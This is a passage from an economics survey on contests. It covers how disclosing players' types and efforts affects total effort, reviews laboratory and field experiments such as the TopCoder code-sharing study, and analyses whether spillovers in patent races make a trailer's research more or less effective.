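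The numbers bear this out at a = −0.5, with costs of 0.146 and 0.854. If three players in four are strong, average effort is 0.3183 when the organiser announces only strong pairs, 0.3180 when the organiser always announces and 0.3175 when the organiser never does. If one in four is strong, the figures are 0.1606, 0.1595 and 0.1602. When the cross-effect is weak, the gain from always announcing over never announcing is approximately

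a²S / 8b⁵,

where S is the average cubed deviation of cost from its mean. S is positive when most players are strong and a few are much weaker. Since a enters as a square, its sign does not matter. The differences are tiny because the effect of a to the first power cancels out, whereas in the choice of a test for players' own costs it does not.

Zhang and Zhou examine partial disclosure in *Information Disclosure in Contests* (2014 draft, published 2016). In their model, one player's value for the prize is public and the other's is private. The organiser can send any signal about the private value, including a noisy one. If that value has only two possible levels, either full disclosure or no disclosure is optimal. With more than two, partial disclosure can produce more effort than either.

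A raffle with a unit cost of 1 illustrates both results. Suppose everyone knows Ann values the prize at 1, and Ben's value is one of two amounts. Total effort is higher under concealment if the geometric mean of Ben's two possible values (the square root of their product) is above Ann's value, and higher under disclosure if it is below. Unlike in Serena's result, the probabilities of the two values do not matter, because Ben knows Ann's value and so she need not consider his beliefs about her.

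Now suppose Ben's value is 0.36, 1.44 or 4, each equally likely. Average total effort is 0.552 under full disclosure, 0.565 under no disclosure, and 0.571 if the organiser reveals only whether the value is 0.36. When Ben is certainly stronger than Ann, the organiser gains by hiding how much stronger, because Ann would reduce her effort if she learned that his value was 4. When Ben is much weaker, the organiser gains by revealing it, because Ann can then rule out this possibility in the other cases.

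Outsiders do not always want more effort in a race, because racing can bring risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that knowledge of rivals' capabilities can have two opposite effects on that risk. The raffle illustrates one way this could happen. A player with a cost of 0.5 supplies 0.44 against a rival who is equally likely to be strong or weak, 0.50 on learning that the rival is strong, and 0.375 on learning that the rival is weak. If racing harder means taking more risks, news of a close race raises risk and news of a wide gap lowers it. In an empowering race, a strong player would reduce effort on learning that the rival is strong and increase it on learning that the rival is weak.

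### When players choose what to reveal

Players can sometimes choose whether to show the evidence they hold. A litigant can disclose a strong document early, and a firm can demonstrate a prototype. Ewerhart and Lareida (2024), in *Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests*, study players who know their own type and can prove it to the rival before the contest. Their main result is that if the same player is the favourite whatever the two types are, both players reveal everything.

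Suppose that everyone knows Ann's unit cost of effort is 0.5 in a raffle for a prize worth 1, and that Ben's is 1 or 2 with equal probability. If Ben can prove nothing, Ann's effort is 0.364. If his cost is 2 and he proves it, Ann needs less effort to stay ahead and cuts hers to 0.320. This raises Ben's payoff from 0.021 to 0.040, so he reveals his cost. Ann then knows that if Ben stays silent, his cost must be 1, and she raises her effort to 0.444. Ben's payoff with a cost of 1 is therefore 0.111, instead of the 0.157 he would get if Ann remained in doubt, and he cannot restore that doubt.

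When Ann's type is private too, she has the opposite motive. The strongest type of favourite reveals herself because the underdog, for whom efforts are substitutes, then exerts less effort. Once the weakest underdogs and the strongest favourites have disclosed their types, the next weakest and next strongest have the same reason to disclose, and this continues until no type can hide by staying silent. Ewerhart and Lareida find that the result holds for continuous ranges of types, for correlated types and when the players move in sequence.

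In the example, disclosure leaves both players worse off on average. Ben's expected payoff before he learns his cost falls from 0.089 if nobody can prove anything to 0.076 if he can prove his cost. Ann's falls from 0.546 to 0.542. Both would gain from a binding agreement to keep quiet, and Ewerhart and Lareida find that full revelation can fail if players can commit in advance. It can also fail if the two players' possible strengths overlap too much, because a player who might turn out to be either favourite or underdog does not have the same clear motive. If players can make claims but not prove them, every underdog would claim to be weak, so rivals ignore what they say, even when a trusted mediator passes it on.

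Ewerhart and Lareida do not study empowering contests, so the result for those contests is an inference. The favourite's response to learning that the underdog is weak should reverse. Under empowerment, efforts are substitutes for the favourite, so it works harder against a weaker underdog. In the cubic model with a = −0.5, a favourite with a cost of 0.2 supplies effort of 0.381 against an underdog with a cost of 0.8, and 0.370 against one with a cost of 0.5. The strongest underdog would therefore reveal first. The weakest favourite would also reveal, to keep the underdog from working harder. All types could still end up revealed, but disclosure would start with the types closest in strength instead of those furthest apart.

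A player who cannot prove their type directly may be able to demonstrate it through a display that lowers their own payoff. Denter, Morgan and Sisak (2022), in *Showing Off or Laying Low?*, model a raffle between an incumbent of known ability and a newcomer whose ability only the newcomer knows. Before the contest, the newcomer can show off, for example with an impressive presentation that does not directly help win the prize. A unit of display lowers the newcomer's payoff by as much as a unit of effort does, so it lowers a more able newcomer's payoff by less.

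Suppose the newcomer's unit cost of effort is 1 if talented and 2 if untalented. An incumbent with a cost of 1.2 supplies more effort against a newcomer known to be talented (0.207) than against one known to be untalented (0.195). Every newcomer would therefore like to look untalented, but a talented one could easily copy any display an untalented one made, so nobody signals. An incumbent with a cost of 1.6 supplies less effort against the talented newcomer (0.148) than against the untalented one (0.154). Every newcomer would then like to look talented, and the talented one can make a display that the untalented one can't match. The newcomer's preference switches when the incumbent's cost equals the geometric mean of the newcomer's two possible costs, here 1.41.

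So a newcomer who is better than the incumbent does not always gain by revealing it. For example, a newcomer with a cost of 1 is better than an incumbent with a cost of 1.2, but revealing this would only make the incumbent try harder. Denter and colleagues prove a similar result for a continuous range of abilities, where only newcomers above a certain level of talent show off, if any do.

The incumbent also benefits, by not wasting effort on a contest they will probably lose. An organiser who wants effort does not, because with two types the newcomer shows off in exactly the cases where concealment would bring more total effort. Denter and colleagues conclude that social norms against showing off raise total effort but make the more talented player less likely to win. They suggest that such norms suit a school that wants its students to work, but not an industry that wants to find the best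 people.

In an earlier paper, *Where Ignorance is Bliss, 'tis Folly to be Wise*, Denter and Sisak (2010) reached the related conclusion that, under mild conditions, letting players decide whether to disclose wastes less effort and produces more efficient outcomes than forcing them to.

These arguments also depend on suppression, because they rely on the incumbent working hardest against an equal. In an empowering contest, the incumbent would work least against an equal. By inference, a newcomer would then gain by looking like a close match, and an exceptional newcomer would have a reason to hide their ability.

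### Showing efforts already made

An organiser can also publish players' efforts so far, as when a crowdsourcing site displays entries as they arrive. In this case, where players have no private types to reveal, later players learn how much effort they have to beat, and early players know that later ones will see their effort.

*Optimal Sequential Contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) describes such a contest by the points at which the organiser discloses the total effort so far. Players who arrive between two disclosures have the same information. A companion paper, *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019), calls one contest more informative than another if it adds disclosures to the other's, so that some players learn more and none learns less. The least informative contest is simultaneous, and in the most informative the organiser discloses total effort after every player. Hinnosaar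 finds that disclosing earlier efforts raises total effort among identical players.

The table shows three players in a raffle for a prize worth 1, with a unit cost of 1.

| What later players see | Efforts, in order of arrival | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.222, 0.222, 0.222 | 0.667 |
| Both see the first player's effort | 0.375, 0.188, 0.188 | 0.750 |
| The last sees the total of the first two | 0.281, 0.281, 0.188 | 0.750 |
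| Each sees the total so far | 0.359, 0.263, 0.167 | 0.789 |

With three identical players, efforts are substitutes near the simultaneous equilibrium, so a player whose effort the others will see gains by doing more. The others cut back by less than the early player adds, so total effort rises. For instance, a last player who sees a total of T raises it to √T. If the first two players add 0.01 to a total of 0.5625, the last player's effort falls by only about 0.003.

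Disclosure has no effect in the special case of two identical players, because the cross-effect is zero when two players are level, whether the contest is empowering or suppressive. If the first player supplies x, the second brings total effort to √x, so the first wins with probability x/√x and has a payoff of √x − x. This payoff is largest at x = 1/4, which is exactly what each player supplies when neither sees the other's effort, so total effort is 1/2 either way.

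When one player is stronger than the other, the effect returns, and its direction depends on whose effort the organiser discloses. In the raffle for the hamper, total purchases rise if Ann, the favourite, buys first and fall if Ben does. An organiser who wants to raise total effort should therefore disclose the favourite's effort and keep the underdog's secret.

Empowerment reverses this advice. It leads a favourite who goes first to commit to less effort, and the underdog responds by doing less too. An underdog who goes first commits to more, and in Kirkegaard's empowering example the favourite cuts back by only a small fraction of the increase. The organiser of such a contest should publish the underdog's effort and hide the favourite's, although the gain in that example is tiny.

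## Controlled experiments

Most laboratory contests use the lottery rule, under which a player's chance of winning is their share of the tickets. This rule makes the contest suppressive by design, so the results cannot show whether contests outside the laboratory are suppressive too. They can show whether people respond to a suppressive rule as the theory predicts, and some do. Many players who face a big spender give up, but many others fight harder, and some cut back for reasons unrelated to the cross-effect.

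### Spending above the equilibrium

Players in these experiments usually spend more than the standard Nash equilibrium predicts. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reports median overspending of 72%. Proposed explanations include mistakes, enjoyment of winning, concern about the rival's payoff and distorted views of probability.

Overspending makes it harder to interpret how players respond to each other. In a raffle for a prize worth 200, when each ticket costs 1, the best response to y tickets is √(200y) − y, which peaks at 50. If winning also brings pleasure worth 144, the peak moves to 86, and two such players spend 72% more than the theory predicts. If a rival goes from 60 tickets to 70, a player who cares only about money cuts back from 49.5 to 48.3, while one who also enjoys winning goes up from 84 to 85. Both responses fit suppression,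 because the first player is behind the rival and the second is ahead. An experimenter therefore has to sort responses by who is leading, not by whether the rival has passed the predicted equilibrium.

### When the second player sees the first player's effort

Sequential contests show these responses most clearly because the second mover knows the rival's effort before choosing a reply. Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, found that favourites who moved first committed more effort than in the simultaneous equilibrium, as Dixit predicted. Underdogs often chose the best response. The players' combined effort was a significantly larger share of the prize than in the simultaneous equilibrium.

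Fonseca (2009), in *An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests*, got a different result for favourites. In the experiment, 120 participants each played 30 rounds against changing opponents for a prize of 200 units. In the unequal contests, each unit bought the strong player 7 balls in the draw and the weak player 3. The table gives average bids in the last ten rounds, when participants were experienced.

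| Contest | Predicted bid | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players, simultaneous | 50 | 85 |
| Unequal players, simultaneous | 42 each | 62 (strong), 61 (weak) |
| Equal players, first mover | 50 | 80 |
| Unequal players, strong first mover | 86 | 64 |

As the theory predicts, players bid less in an uneven contest than in an even one, and the strong and weak players bid about the same amount. The theory also predicts that a strong player who moves first will bid twice as much as in the simultaneous contest, shutting the weak player out. But the strong player's bid rose only from 62 to 64, which was not a statistically significant increase.

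Many weak second movers gave up anyway. In 66 of the 150 pairings in those rounds, the strong player bid between 60 and 100 and the weak one replied with almost nothing. (Fonseca puts this at 39%, but 66 out of 150 is 44%.) The most profitable reply to a bid of 60 is 27 units, and it falls to zero only when the strong player bids 86, so some of these players gave up too early. Many others replied with very large bids, which pulled the average reply above the best response. In the equal contests, too, second movers tended to either outbid the first mover or drop out. Deviating from the best response cost second movers an average of 26 units a round in the equal contests and cost the weak players 17.

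Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista, in *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, found the same split among 176 students at the University of South Carolina. In one treatment both players valued the prize at 500 points. The theory predicts bids of 125 each, but in the last 15 of 30 rounds first movers averaged 251 and second movers 208. The best reply to 251 is only 103. Of the second movers' 360 decisions, 86 left them with at most a 10% chance of winning, and 64 of those were bids of zero. Another 33 matched the first mover's bid, and 57 were slightly higher, giving a 50% to 60% chance of winning.

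Brookins and colleagues also fitted curves to the second movers' replies, grouping players by how much they valued the prize. Most of the curves rise and then fall, like the best response in the lottery, though the fall tends to be shallower than predicted. This hump is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because the average reply would also rise and then fall if some second movers simply matched the rival and others quit, with more quitting as matching costs more. Such players would produce a hump under a neutral or empowering rule too. The experiment used only the lottery rule, so we cannot tell whether the hump comes from these habits or from a response to marginal effectiveness.

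A player who falls behind in a contest with several rounds has another reason to cut back, which is that they have less to gain from the next round. Suppose two equal players meet in a best-of-three raffle for a prize worth 1. Each would expect to gain 1/4 from a third round. The winner of the first round can therefore gain 3/4 by also winning the second, while the loser can gain only 1/4 by forcing a third. In equilibrium the winner spends 0.141 in the second round and the loser 0.047, although the raffle's rules favor neither player. In laboratory experiments, Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2010), in *Best-of-Three Contests*, found effort patterns consistent with this "strategic momentum". Because the trailer spends less due to the smaller stake, the drop in effort is not evidence of suppression.

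### Discouragement under a neutral rule

An experimenter can remove the cross-effect and see whether players still respond to each other. Gill and Prowse (2012) did this in *A Structural Analysis of Disappointment Aversion in a Real Effort Competition*. Players had two minutes to drag sliders on a screen to their midpoints, and their score was the number they placed correctly. The second mover saw the first mover's score before starting. A player's percentage chance of winning was 50 plus their own score minus the rival's, which is the Che–Gale rule. Placing one more slider correctly therefore added one percentage point to a player's chance of winning, whatever the rival's score.

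With this rule, a second mover who values money and dislikes effort should ignore the first mover's score. Gill and Prowse show that this remains true if the player also dislikes risk, enjoys winning or dislikes unequal pay. These preferences change how much better winning is than losing, but that difference still doesn't depend on anyone's effort.

In the experiment, 120 students played ten rounds for prizes between £0.10 and £3.90. When the prize was £3.90, an increase of 40 sliders in the first mover's score lowered the second mover's score by about 6 sliders, or 24% of the average score. For prizes below £2, the first mover's score had no significant effect.

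Gill and Prowse attribute the response to disappointment aversion, which means that doing worse than expected hurts more than doing better than expected pleases. A player with an even chance of winning will end up far from their expectation either way, while one with a 5% chance loses little by losing. If the prize is worth v and the chance of winning is P, the player's expected payoff is

vP − λvP(1 − P) − cost of effort,

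where λ measures the strength of the aversion. A hard-working rival lowers P, and with it the gain from raising P a little further. Gill and Prowse estimate that λ averages 1.73, with wide variation between people. At that value, starting from an even contest, each extra slider by the first mover lowers the second mover's return to one more slider by about 3.5%.

Disappointment aversion reduces a player's incentive when the rival does more, whether the player is ahead or behind, so efforts can be substitutes for both players at once. A success function alone cannot produce this, because the two cross-effects must sum to zero. A trailer who cuts back when the leader does more may therefore be responding to suppression or to the prospect of disappointment. We can distinguish the two by how the leader responds when the trailer does more, since the leader works harder under suppression but eases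 off under disappointment aversion in a neutral contest.

The discouragement effect is in doubt. In *Disappointment Aversion and Social Comparisons in a Real-Effort Competition*, Gächter, Huang and Sefton repeated the experiment in three waves with 540 participants and found no evidence of disappointment aversion. In a third of the sessions, players competed against a "given number" instead of a person, and they behaved much like the others. The first wave used smaller screens, which made the task harder. The later two matched the original slider length, and the third also used the original prizes.

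The null result fits the neutral rule, but effort in this task may respond too weakly to incentives to reveal a cross-effect. In the repeated experiment, first movers placed only about 0.25 more sliders for each extra pound of prize, compared with 0.67 in the original. Raising the prize from £0.10 to £3.90 added about one slider to a score of more than 20. If multiplying the prize by 39 has so little effect, an experimenter could not expect to detect the effect of a rival's effort that changes the return to a slider by a few per cent. Contests in which players buy tickets with money are better for testing this, because the experimenter knows the cost of effort and players can change their effort freely.

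### Revealing types, numbers and efforts

Brookins and colleagues tested type disclosure by comparing two of their treatments. The players' values for the prize varied between 100 and 900 points. In one treatment both players saw both values, while in the other each saw only their own. The theory predicts nearly equal total bids, 228 points with disclosure and 232 without. In the last 15 rounds the totals were 451 and 439, a difference well within the margin of error.

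Disclosure was unlikely to affect bids in this design. The second mover sees the first mover's bid, so the first mover's value does not affect the best reply. The first mover's best bid does depend on the rival's value. For a first mover with a value of 500, it is 208 against a rival whose value is 300 and 78 against one whose value is 800. But first movers bid about half their own value on average, a rule of thumb that ignores the rival's value. Testing Serena's rule of announcing types only when both players are strong would require simultaneous bids and a separate treatment for each announcement policy.

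Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, study a related kind of disclosure. Identical players first choose between entering a raffle and taking a fixed payment, and the experimenter then tells the entrants how many there are or doesn't. The theory predicts that disclosure doesn't affect average spending. For example, suppose an entrant in a raffle for a prize worth 1 is equally likely to face one rival or none. An informed entrant bids 0.25 in the first case and nothing in the second, and an uninformed one bids 0.125 in both.

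In the experiment, disclosure made no difference when the fixed payment was low and most players were likely to enter. When the payment was high and entrants were few, disclosure raised total spending strongly. Entrants who knew they faced only one or two rivals overspent by more than enough to offset the lone entrants who spent nothing. Boosey and colleagues attribute this to a mixture of enjoyment of winning and regret at having given up the fixed payment.

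This experiment is only a related test because the players are identical, so there are no types to reveal, and knowing the number of rivals is different from knowing whether a rival is ahead. Still, the result shows why it is risky to infer the sign of the cross-effect from how disclosure changes effort. The raffle is suppressive, yet telling players more raised their effort, for psychological reasons that the theory of the cross-effect leaves out.

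*Simultaneous versus sequential all-pay auctions* (Jian, Li and Liu, 2017) finds that the expected highest effort is lower when later players see earlier players' efforts than when all players choose at once. Disclosure raises total effort in Hinnosaar's raffles, but an organiser who wants the single best entry cares more about the highest effort.

### Sharing code in a programming contest

A field experiment by Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, comes closer to changing the institution itself. It ran on TopCoder, a programming contest platform, where 733 members signed up to write an algorithm that annotates genetic sequences for Harvard Medical School. Boudreau and Lakhani matched them by skill and split them at random into three groups of about 244, each of which competed for two weeks. In the open group, members could immediately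 see every submitted program. In the closed group, they saw only each other's scores and ranks. The third group switched from closed to open after a week.

| | Closed | Switched | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

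Sharing lowered participation and effort. Participants in the open group made 3.0 submissions each, against 6.9 in the closed group. (The paper prints 3.9 for the open group, but 99 submissions from 33 people is 3.0.) They reported working 10.0 hours, against 14.1 in the closed group, though only 60% answered that survey. The best programs were much better in the open group, though the median was no higher. Of the open group's 33 active members, 30 read other people's code, looking at 34 programs each on average. The open group tried 19 approaches, against 27 in the closed group.

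In the open contest, the leader's work helps everyone behind, but the scores don't show whether it is empowering. They measure how good the trailers' programs became, not how much one more hour of work raised a trailer's chance of winning. Sharing could increase the effect of that hour, because a trailer who starts from the leader's code needs only a small improvement to take first place, or decrease it, because rivals can copy the improvement within minutes. Copying also reduces the work needed to reach a given score. As with the slipstream in a cycling race, whether this counts as empowerment depends on the unit of effort.

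The drop in effort doesn't settle the sign of the cross-effect either. The open group's prize money was split equally between the best programs and the earlier code they drew on, so the prizes for the best programs were half as large as in the closed group. Smaller prizes alone would reduce effort, and so would the chance to wait for someone else's solution. Hundreds of people took part, but there was only one contest under each rule, so the comparison between rules rests on one observation of each. The group that switched fell between the other two on most measures, which makes a chance result less likely.

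Measuring marginal effectiveness directly from who wins would take a very large number of contests. An experimenter would have to vary both the leader's and the trailer's effort and compare win rates across the four combinations. In the raffle where Ann holds 3 or 4 tickets and Ben 1 or 2, Ann's extra ticket changes the effect of Ben's extra ticket on his chance of winning by 1/60. The experimenter would need about 47,000 raffles for an estimate of that size to be two standard errors from zero.

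### An experiment that would assign the sign

None of these experiments assigns the sign of the cross-effect to players at random. The simplest design that would do so changes one cell of the raffle table. Ann leads with 3 or 4 tickets, and Ben has 1 or 2. Ann's chance of winning is 0.75 at 3 against 1, 0.80 at 4 against 1 and 0.60 at 3 against 2. The experimenter sets her chance at 4 against 2 to 0.69 for one group of players (suppressive), 0.65 for a second (neutral) and 0.61 for a third (empowering).

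Each player takes one role against a computer, sees the chances and names the highest price they would pay for one more ticket. The experimenter then draws a price at random and sells the ticket if the price is no higher than the player's answer, which gives players a reason to answer truthfully. For a prize of £10, players who care only about expected money would name these prices:

| Rule | Ben's second ticket, Ann has 3 | Ben's second ticket, Ann has 4 | Ann's fourth ticket, Ben has 1 | Ann's fourth ticket, Ben has 2 |
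|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressive | £1.50 | £1.10 | £0.50 | £0.90 |
| Neutral | £1.50 | £1.50 | £0.50 | £0.50 |
| Empowering | £1.50 | £1.90 | £0.50 | £0.10 |

This design avoids several of the problems above. Players state what a ticket is worth to them, so the experimenter doesn't need thousands of draws to estimate win rates. Enjoyment of winning doesn't disturb the pattern, because it raises every price in the same proportion. Playing against a computer removes any wish to beat or punish another person, which can affect spending. Gächter and colleagues cite an experiment by Benedikt Herrmann and Henrik Orzen in which second movers spent more against a person than against a computer.

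The neutral group is essential. If Ben had the average disappointment aversion that Gill and Prowse estimated, he would pay 59p for his second ticket under any of the rules when Ann has 3. When she has 4, he would pay 17p under the suppressive rule, 33p under the neutral one and 55p under the empowering one. His price falls under all three rules, so an experimenter who ran only the empowering contest would mistake it for a suppressive one. Comparing the groups still puts the rules in the right order.

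An experiment could then test the predictions about information by using the same three rules with more levels of effort. Pairs of people would compete under each rule, and the experimenter would tell a random half of the pairs their own costs. But when the cross-effect is weak, the cubic model's running example predicts that effort would change by only a few per cent, and players in such experiments routinely overspend by far more than that.

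A laboratory experiment can only test how people respond to a cross-effect whose sign the experimenter has chosen. To find the sign in a real institution, an experimenter would have to run many programming contests with the same prizes, some with open code and others with closed code. In both kinds, the experimenter could pay randomly chosen leaders and trailers to work extra hours. The cross-effect would be positive if the trailers' paid hours raised their chance of winning by more in contests where the leader was also paid to work extra, and negative if by less.

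## Research and patent races

Sorokin and Matros's main example of an institution that determines the sign of the cross-effect is patent law. They imagine two firms racing for a patent, alike except that one is currently investing more. If patents are strong and imitation is hard, extra research by the leader gives it more exclusive control of the leading line of research. The trailer's next unit of research then achieves less, which they class as suppression. If protection is weak, the leader's findings spread through reverse engineering, licensing and staff who change jobs, so the trailer's next unit of research achieves more. They class this as empowerment.

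The first half of the claim is easy to accept because the usual success functions are suppressive even without a patent. The second half holds only if the leaks are strong enough to reverse that suppression. Sorokin and Matros describe the mechanism in words but do not derive it from a model of spillovers (the benefits that one firm's research brings to others). The calculations in the next two subsections are an attempt to do so and are not from their paper.

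### Copying that adds to a rival's effort

Suppose the race is a lottery contest, and a share s of each firm's research, less than one, also counts as research by its rival. If the leader supplies x and the trailer y, the trailer's chance of winning is

(y + sx) / ((1 + s)(x + y)).

Differentiating in y gives the trailer's marginal effectiveness:

(1 − s)/(1 + s) × x / (x + y)².

The spillover s only multiplies the trailer's marginal effectiveness in the ordinary raffle by a constant, so the contest is suppressive for every s below one. With s = 0.5, the constant is 1/3. If the trailer holds 1 unit and the leader goes from 3 to 4, the trailer's marginal effectiveness falls from 0.0625 to 0.0533, the same 15% drop as without the spillover.

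This race is equivalent to one in which a coin toss decides the winner with probability 2s/(1 + s) and the raffle decides otherwise. Easy copying therefore weakens both firms' incentives, and at s = 0.5 two equal firms each exert a third of the effort they would without copying. Copying raises the trailer's chance of winning, but the leader's work replaces some of the trailer's own work without making that work more productive.

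### Copying that makes a rival more productive

Spillovers could instead raise the return to the trailer's own research. A published method, for example, is useful only to a laboratory that runs experiments with it. Let each unit of the trailer's effort count A(x) times, where A rises with the leader's effort x. The trailer's chance of winning is

p = A(x)y / (x + A(x)y),

and its marginal effectiveness is A(x)x / (x + A(x)y)².

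Let η be the elasticity of A with respect to x, meaning the percentage by which the trailer's productivity rises when the leader's effort rises by 1%. In the same terms, the numerator of the marginal effectiveness rises by η + 1. The leader's weight x makes up a share 1 − p of the total and grows by 1, while the trailer's weight makes up a share p and grows by η, so the squared denominator rises by 2(1 − p + ηp). The difference is

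η + 1 − 2(1 − p + ηp) = (η − 1)(1 − 2p).

If the trailer is the underdog, p is below one half and the expression has the sign of η − 1, so the leader's effort makes the trailer's effort more effective only if the elasticity η is above one. Raising both weights to a power r multiplies the expression by r but does not change this threshold. Patents that block the trailer's research make η negative, so the leader's effort reduces the effectiveness of the trailer's effort more strongly.

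In the table's starting case, the leader exerts 3 units of effort and the trailer exerts 1. The leader wins with probability 0.75, and the trailer's marginal effectiveness is 0.188. The leader then raises its effort to 4 units.

| Elasticity η | Trailer's marginal effectiveness | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (blocking patents) | 0.146 | 0.82 |
| 0 (no spillover) | 0.160 | 0.80 |
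| 0.5 | 0.174 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.213 | 0.69 |

The last column is a serious problem for the claim. Once η exceeds one, the leader's extra research helps the trailer more than it helps the leader and lowers the leader's own chance of winning. A firm that wanted only to win would not do that research, so in a lottery contest with this kind of spillover, empowerment occurs only at efforts that no leader would choose.

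If the leader also learns from the trailer, the ratio of the two firms' weights is x/A(x) to y/A(y). This is a ratio-form contest with the impact function x/A(x), and such contests are suppressive whenever more effort raises a firm's weight.

The result depends on the lottery rule, which is itself suppressive. Under the Che–Gale rule, which is neutral, suppose that only the trailer learns and that its chance of winning is 1/2 + 0.1(A(x)y − x). Its marginal effectiveness is then 0.1A(x), which rises with the leader's effort for any positive η. If A(x) = √x and the trailer supplies 1 unit, raising the leader's effort from 4 to 5 increases the trailer's marginal effectiveness from 0.20 to 0.22. It also cuts the trailer's chance of winning from 0.30 to 0.22, so the leader has a reason to supply the extra effort.

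If both firms learn under this rule, the cross-effect depends on how A curves. When each extra unit of a rival's research teaches less than the one before, the contest is suppressive again, because the trailer's next discovery leaks to a leader who has more research under way that can use it. So easy imitation can make a race empowering only if knowledge flows mostly from the leader to the trailer, the trailer has to work to use it, and the role of luck does not already make the contest strongly suppressive.

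### Firms choose how much leaks

A firm that makes a discovery can patent it, license it or keep it secret, so the spillover depends on the firm's choice as well as on the law. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms racing to finish a product. Each can develop it with an old technology or first search for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it, which reveals the discovery, and then sell the rival a licence.

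Suppose the prize is worth 10, each firm pays 1 a year while the race lasts, and a firm succeeds at a rate of 1 a year with the old technology and 2 with the new. Without a licence, the patent holder uses the new technology and the rival the old, so the holder wins with probability 2/3 and expects a net payoff of 6.33, while the rival expects 3. If the holder sells the rival a licence for 1.75, each wins with probability 1/2. The rival still expects 3, but the holder now expects 6.50 because the race ends sooner and costs less. A leader can therefore profit from doubling the trailer's productivity, which answers the objection that no leader would do so.

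Sorokin and Matros list licensing among the channels through which knowledge spreads when protection is weak, but in Kim and Poggi's model a firm can license a technology only because a patent protects it. Weaker patents can also make firms more secretive. The model includes a prior-use defence, which lets a firm keep using a technology it discovered independently even after a rival patents it. If that defence is strong and the prize is large, firms conceal their discoveries and no knowledge spreads. Firms disclose and license if the defence is weak, or if it is strong but the prize is of intermediate size. Patent strength alone therefore does not determine whether the leader's research reaches the trailer.

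Disclosure can also change what the trailer works on. Under some conditions, a firm that learns its rival has discovered the faster technology stops searching for it and puts all its effort into developing the product with the old one. A model with only one kind of effort cannot represent this switch.

### Spillovers into the prize

Research by one firm can also change what winning is worth. A leader's trials of a new kind of drug might persuade doctors to use it, which would enlarge the market for whichever firm wins. The larger market would change the trailer's incentive, but the cross-effect concerns only the chance of winning.

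Contest theorists have studied such spillovers mostly in contests where the higher effort always wins. In *Contests with Rank-Order Spillovers*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (2009) let each player's payoff rise or fall in proportion to the rival's effort, at one rate for the winner and another for the loser. With the same rule for winning, their framework covers both research races in which a rival's work provides useful information and lawsuits in which the loser pays part of the winner's costs. In *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers*, Betto and Thomas (2024) let the value of the prize depend on both players' efforts in more general ways. They prove that a two-player contest has exactly one equilibrium and that a player with higher costs and a lower value for the prize can get the higher payoff. Some players would gain by committing to a handicap that raised their own costs.

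In the raffle, a spillover into the prize can easily be mistaken for empowerment. Suppose that a 1% rise in the leader's effort makes the prize ε% more valuable to the trailer. The same rise reduces the trailer's marginal effectiveness by (1 − 2p)%, where p is the trailer's chance of winning, so the trailer wants to do more whenever ε exceeds 1 − 2p. For a trailer with a 1/4 chance of winning, that threshold is only 0.5. In the raffle for the hamper, Ben cut back from 1 ticket to about 0.6 when Ann went from 3 to 4. If the hamper's value to him had risen in proportion to her tickets, he would have gone up to 1.33 instead. An economist who saw only the two firms' research budgets could not tell such a spillover from an empowering success function.

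### Laggards and neck-and-neck firms

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), which Sorokin and Matros cite when they discuss patent protection, studies how competition between firms selling similar products affects innovation. In its model, two firms in an industry are either level or one step apart in technology. The firm behind, the laggard, can catch up by doing research, and it also catches up at a rate h by copying, even if it spends nothing.

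In industries where firms are level, more competition lowers their profits, so they do more research to get ahead. In industries with a leader and a laggard, the laggard does less, because catching up would only bring it level, where profits are now low. Overall innovation can therefore rise and then fall as competition increases.

Copying in this model supplements the laggard's research without making that research more productive. The formulas imply that the laggard does less research when copying is easier. If the leader's profit is half the industry's revenue and competition is in the middle of its range, raising the copying rate h from 0 to 0.2 cuts the laggard's research rate from 0.46 to 0.34 but raises its total catch-up rate from 0.46 to 0.54. The leader does no research while it is a step ahead, because copying would stop it from getting further ahead. The model therefore includes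 no extra effort by the leader that could produce a cross-effect.

Aghion and colleagues studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994, which gave 354 industry-year observations. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by firms' profit margins, with lower margins indicating more competition. Innovation was highest where margins averaged about 5%. The pattern held when they used privatisations, the European single market and rulings by the competition authority to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused.

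They also measured how far firms lagged behind the most productive firm in their industry. When the average margin was one percentage point lower, this gap was about 0.9 percentage points wider, as the model predicts. Innovation rose and fell more steeply with competition in industries where firms had similar productivity. These results are industry averages, so they do not show how one firm responded when a particular rival did more, or how effective its research was.

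### Knowledge spillovers and business stealing

Research by one firm can help others that use similar technology and hurt others that sell to the same customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, tried to separate these effects. Their 2010 working paper covers 715 American firms from 1981 to 2001. They measured how close two firms were in technology by comparing the fields where they patented, and how close they were in the market by comparing the industries where they sold. IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel were all close in technology, but of these only IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and only Intel and Motorola in semiconductors.

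For each firm, they then calculated two totals of other firms' research, one weighted by closeness in technology and the other by closeness in the market. A firm's stock market value rose with the first total and fell with the second. Knowledge spillovers outweighed business stealing, and the published paper concludes that society's return on research is at least twice the return to the firm that pays for it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. They estimated a return of 58% to society and 14% to the firm.

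These estimates measure the level of spillovers. Bloom and colleagues explain that spillovers raise a firm's average return on its research, but that theory does not determine whether they raise the return on the next dollar. This second effect is closest to the cross-effect.

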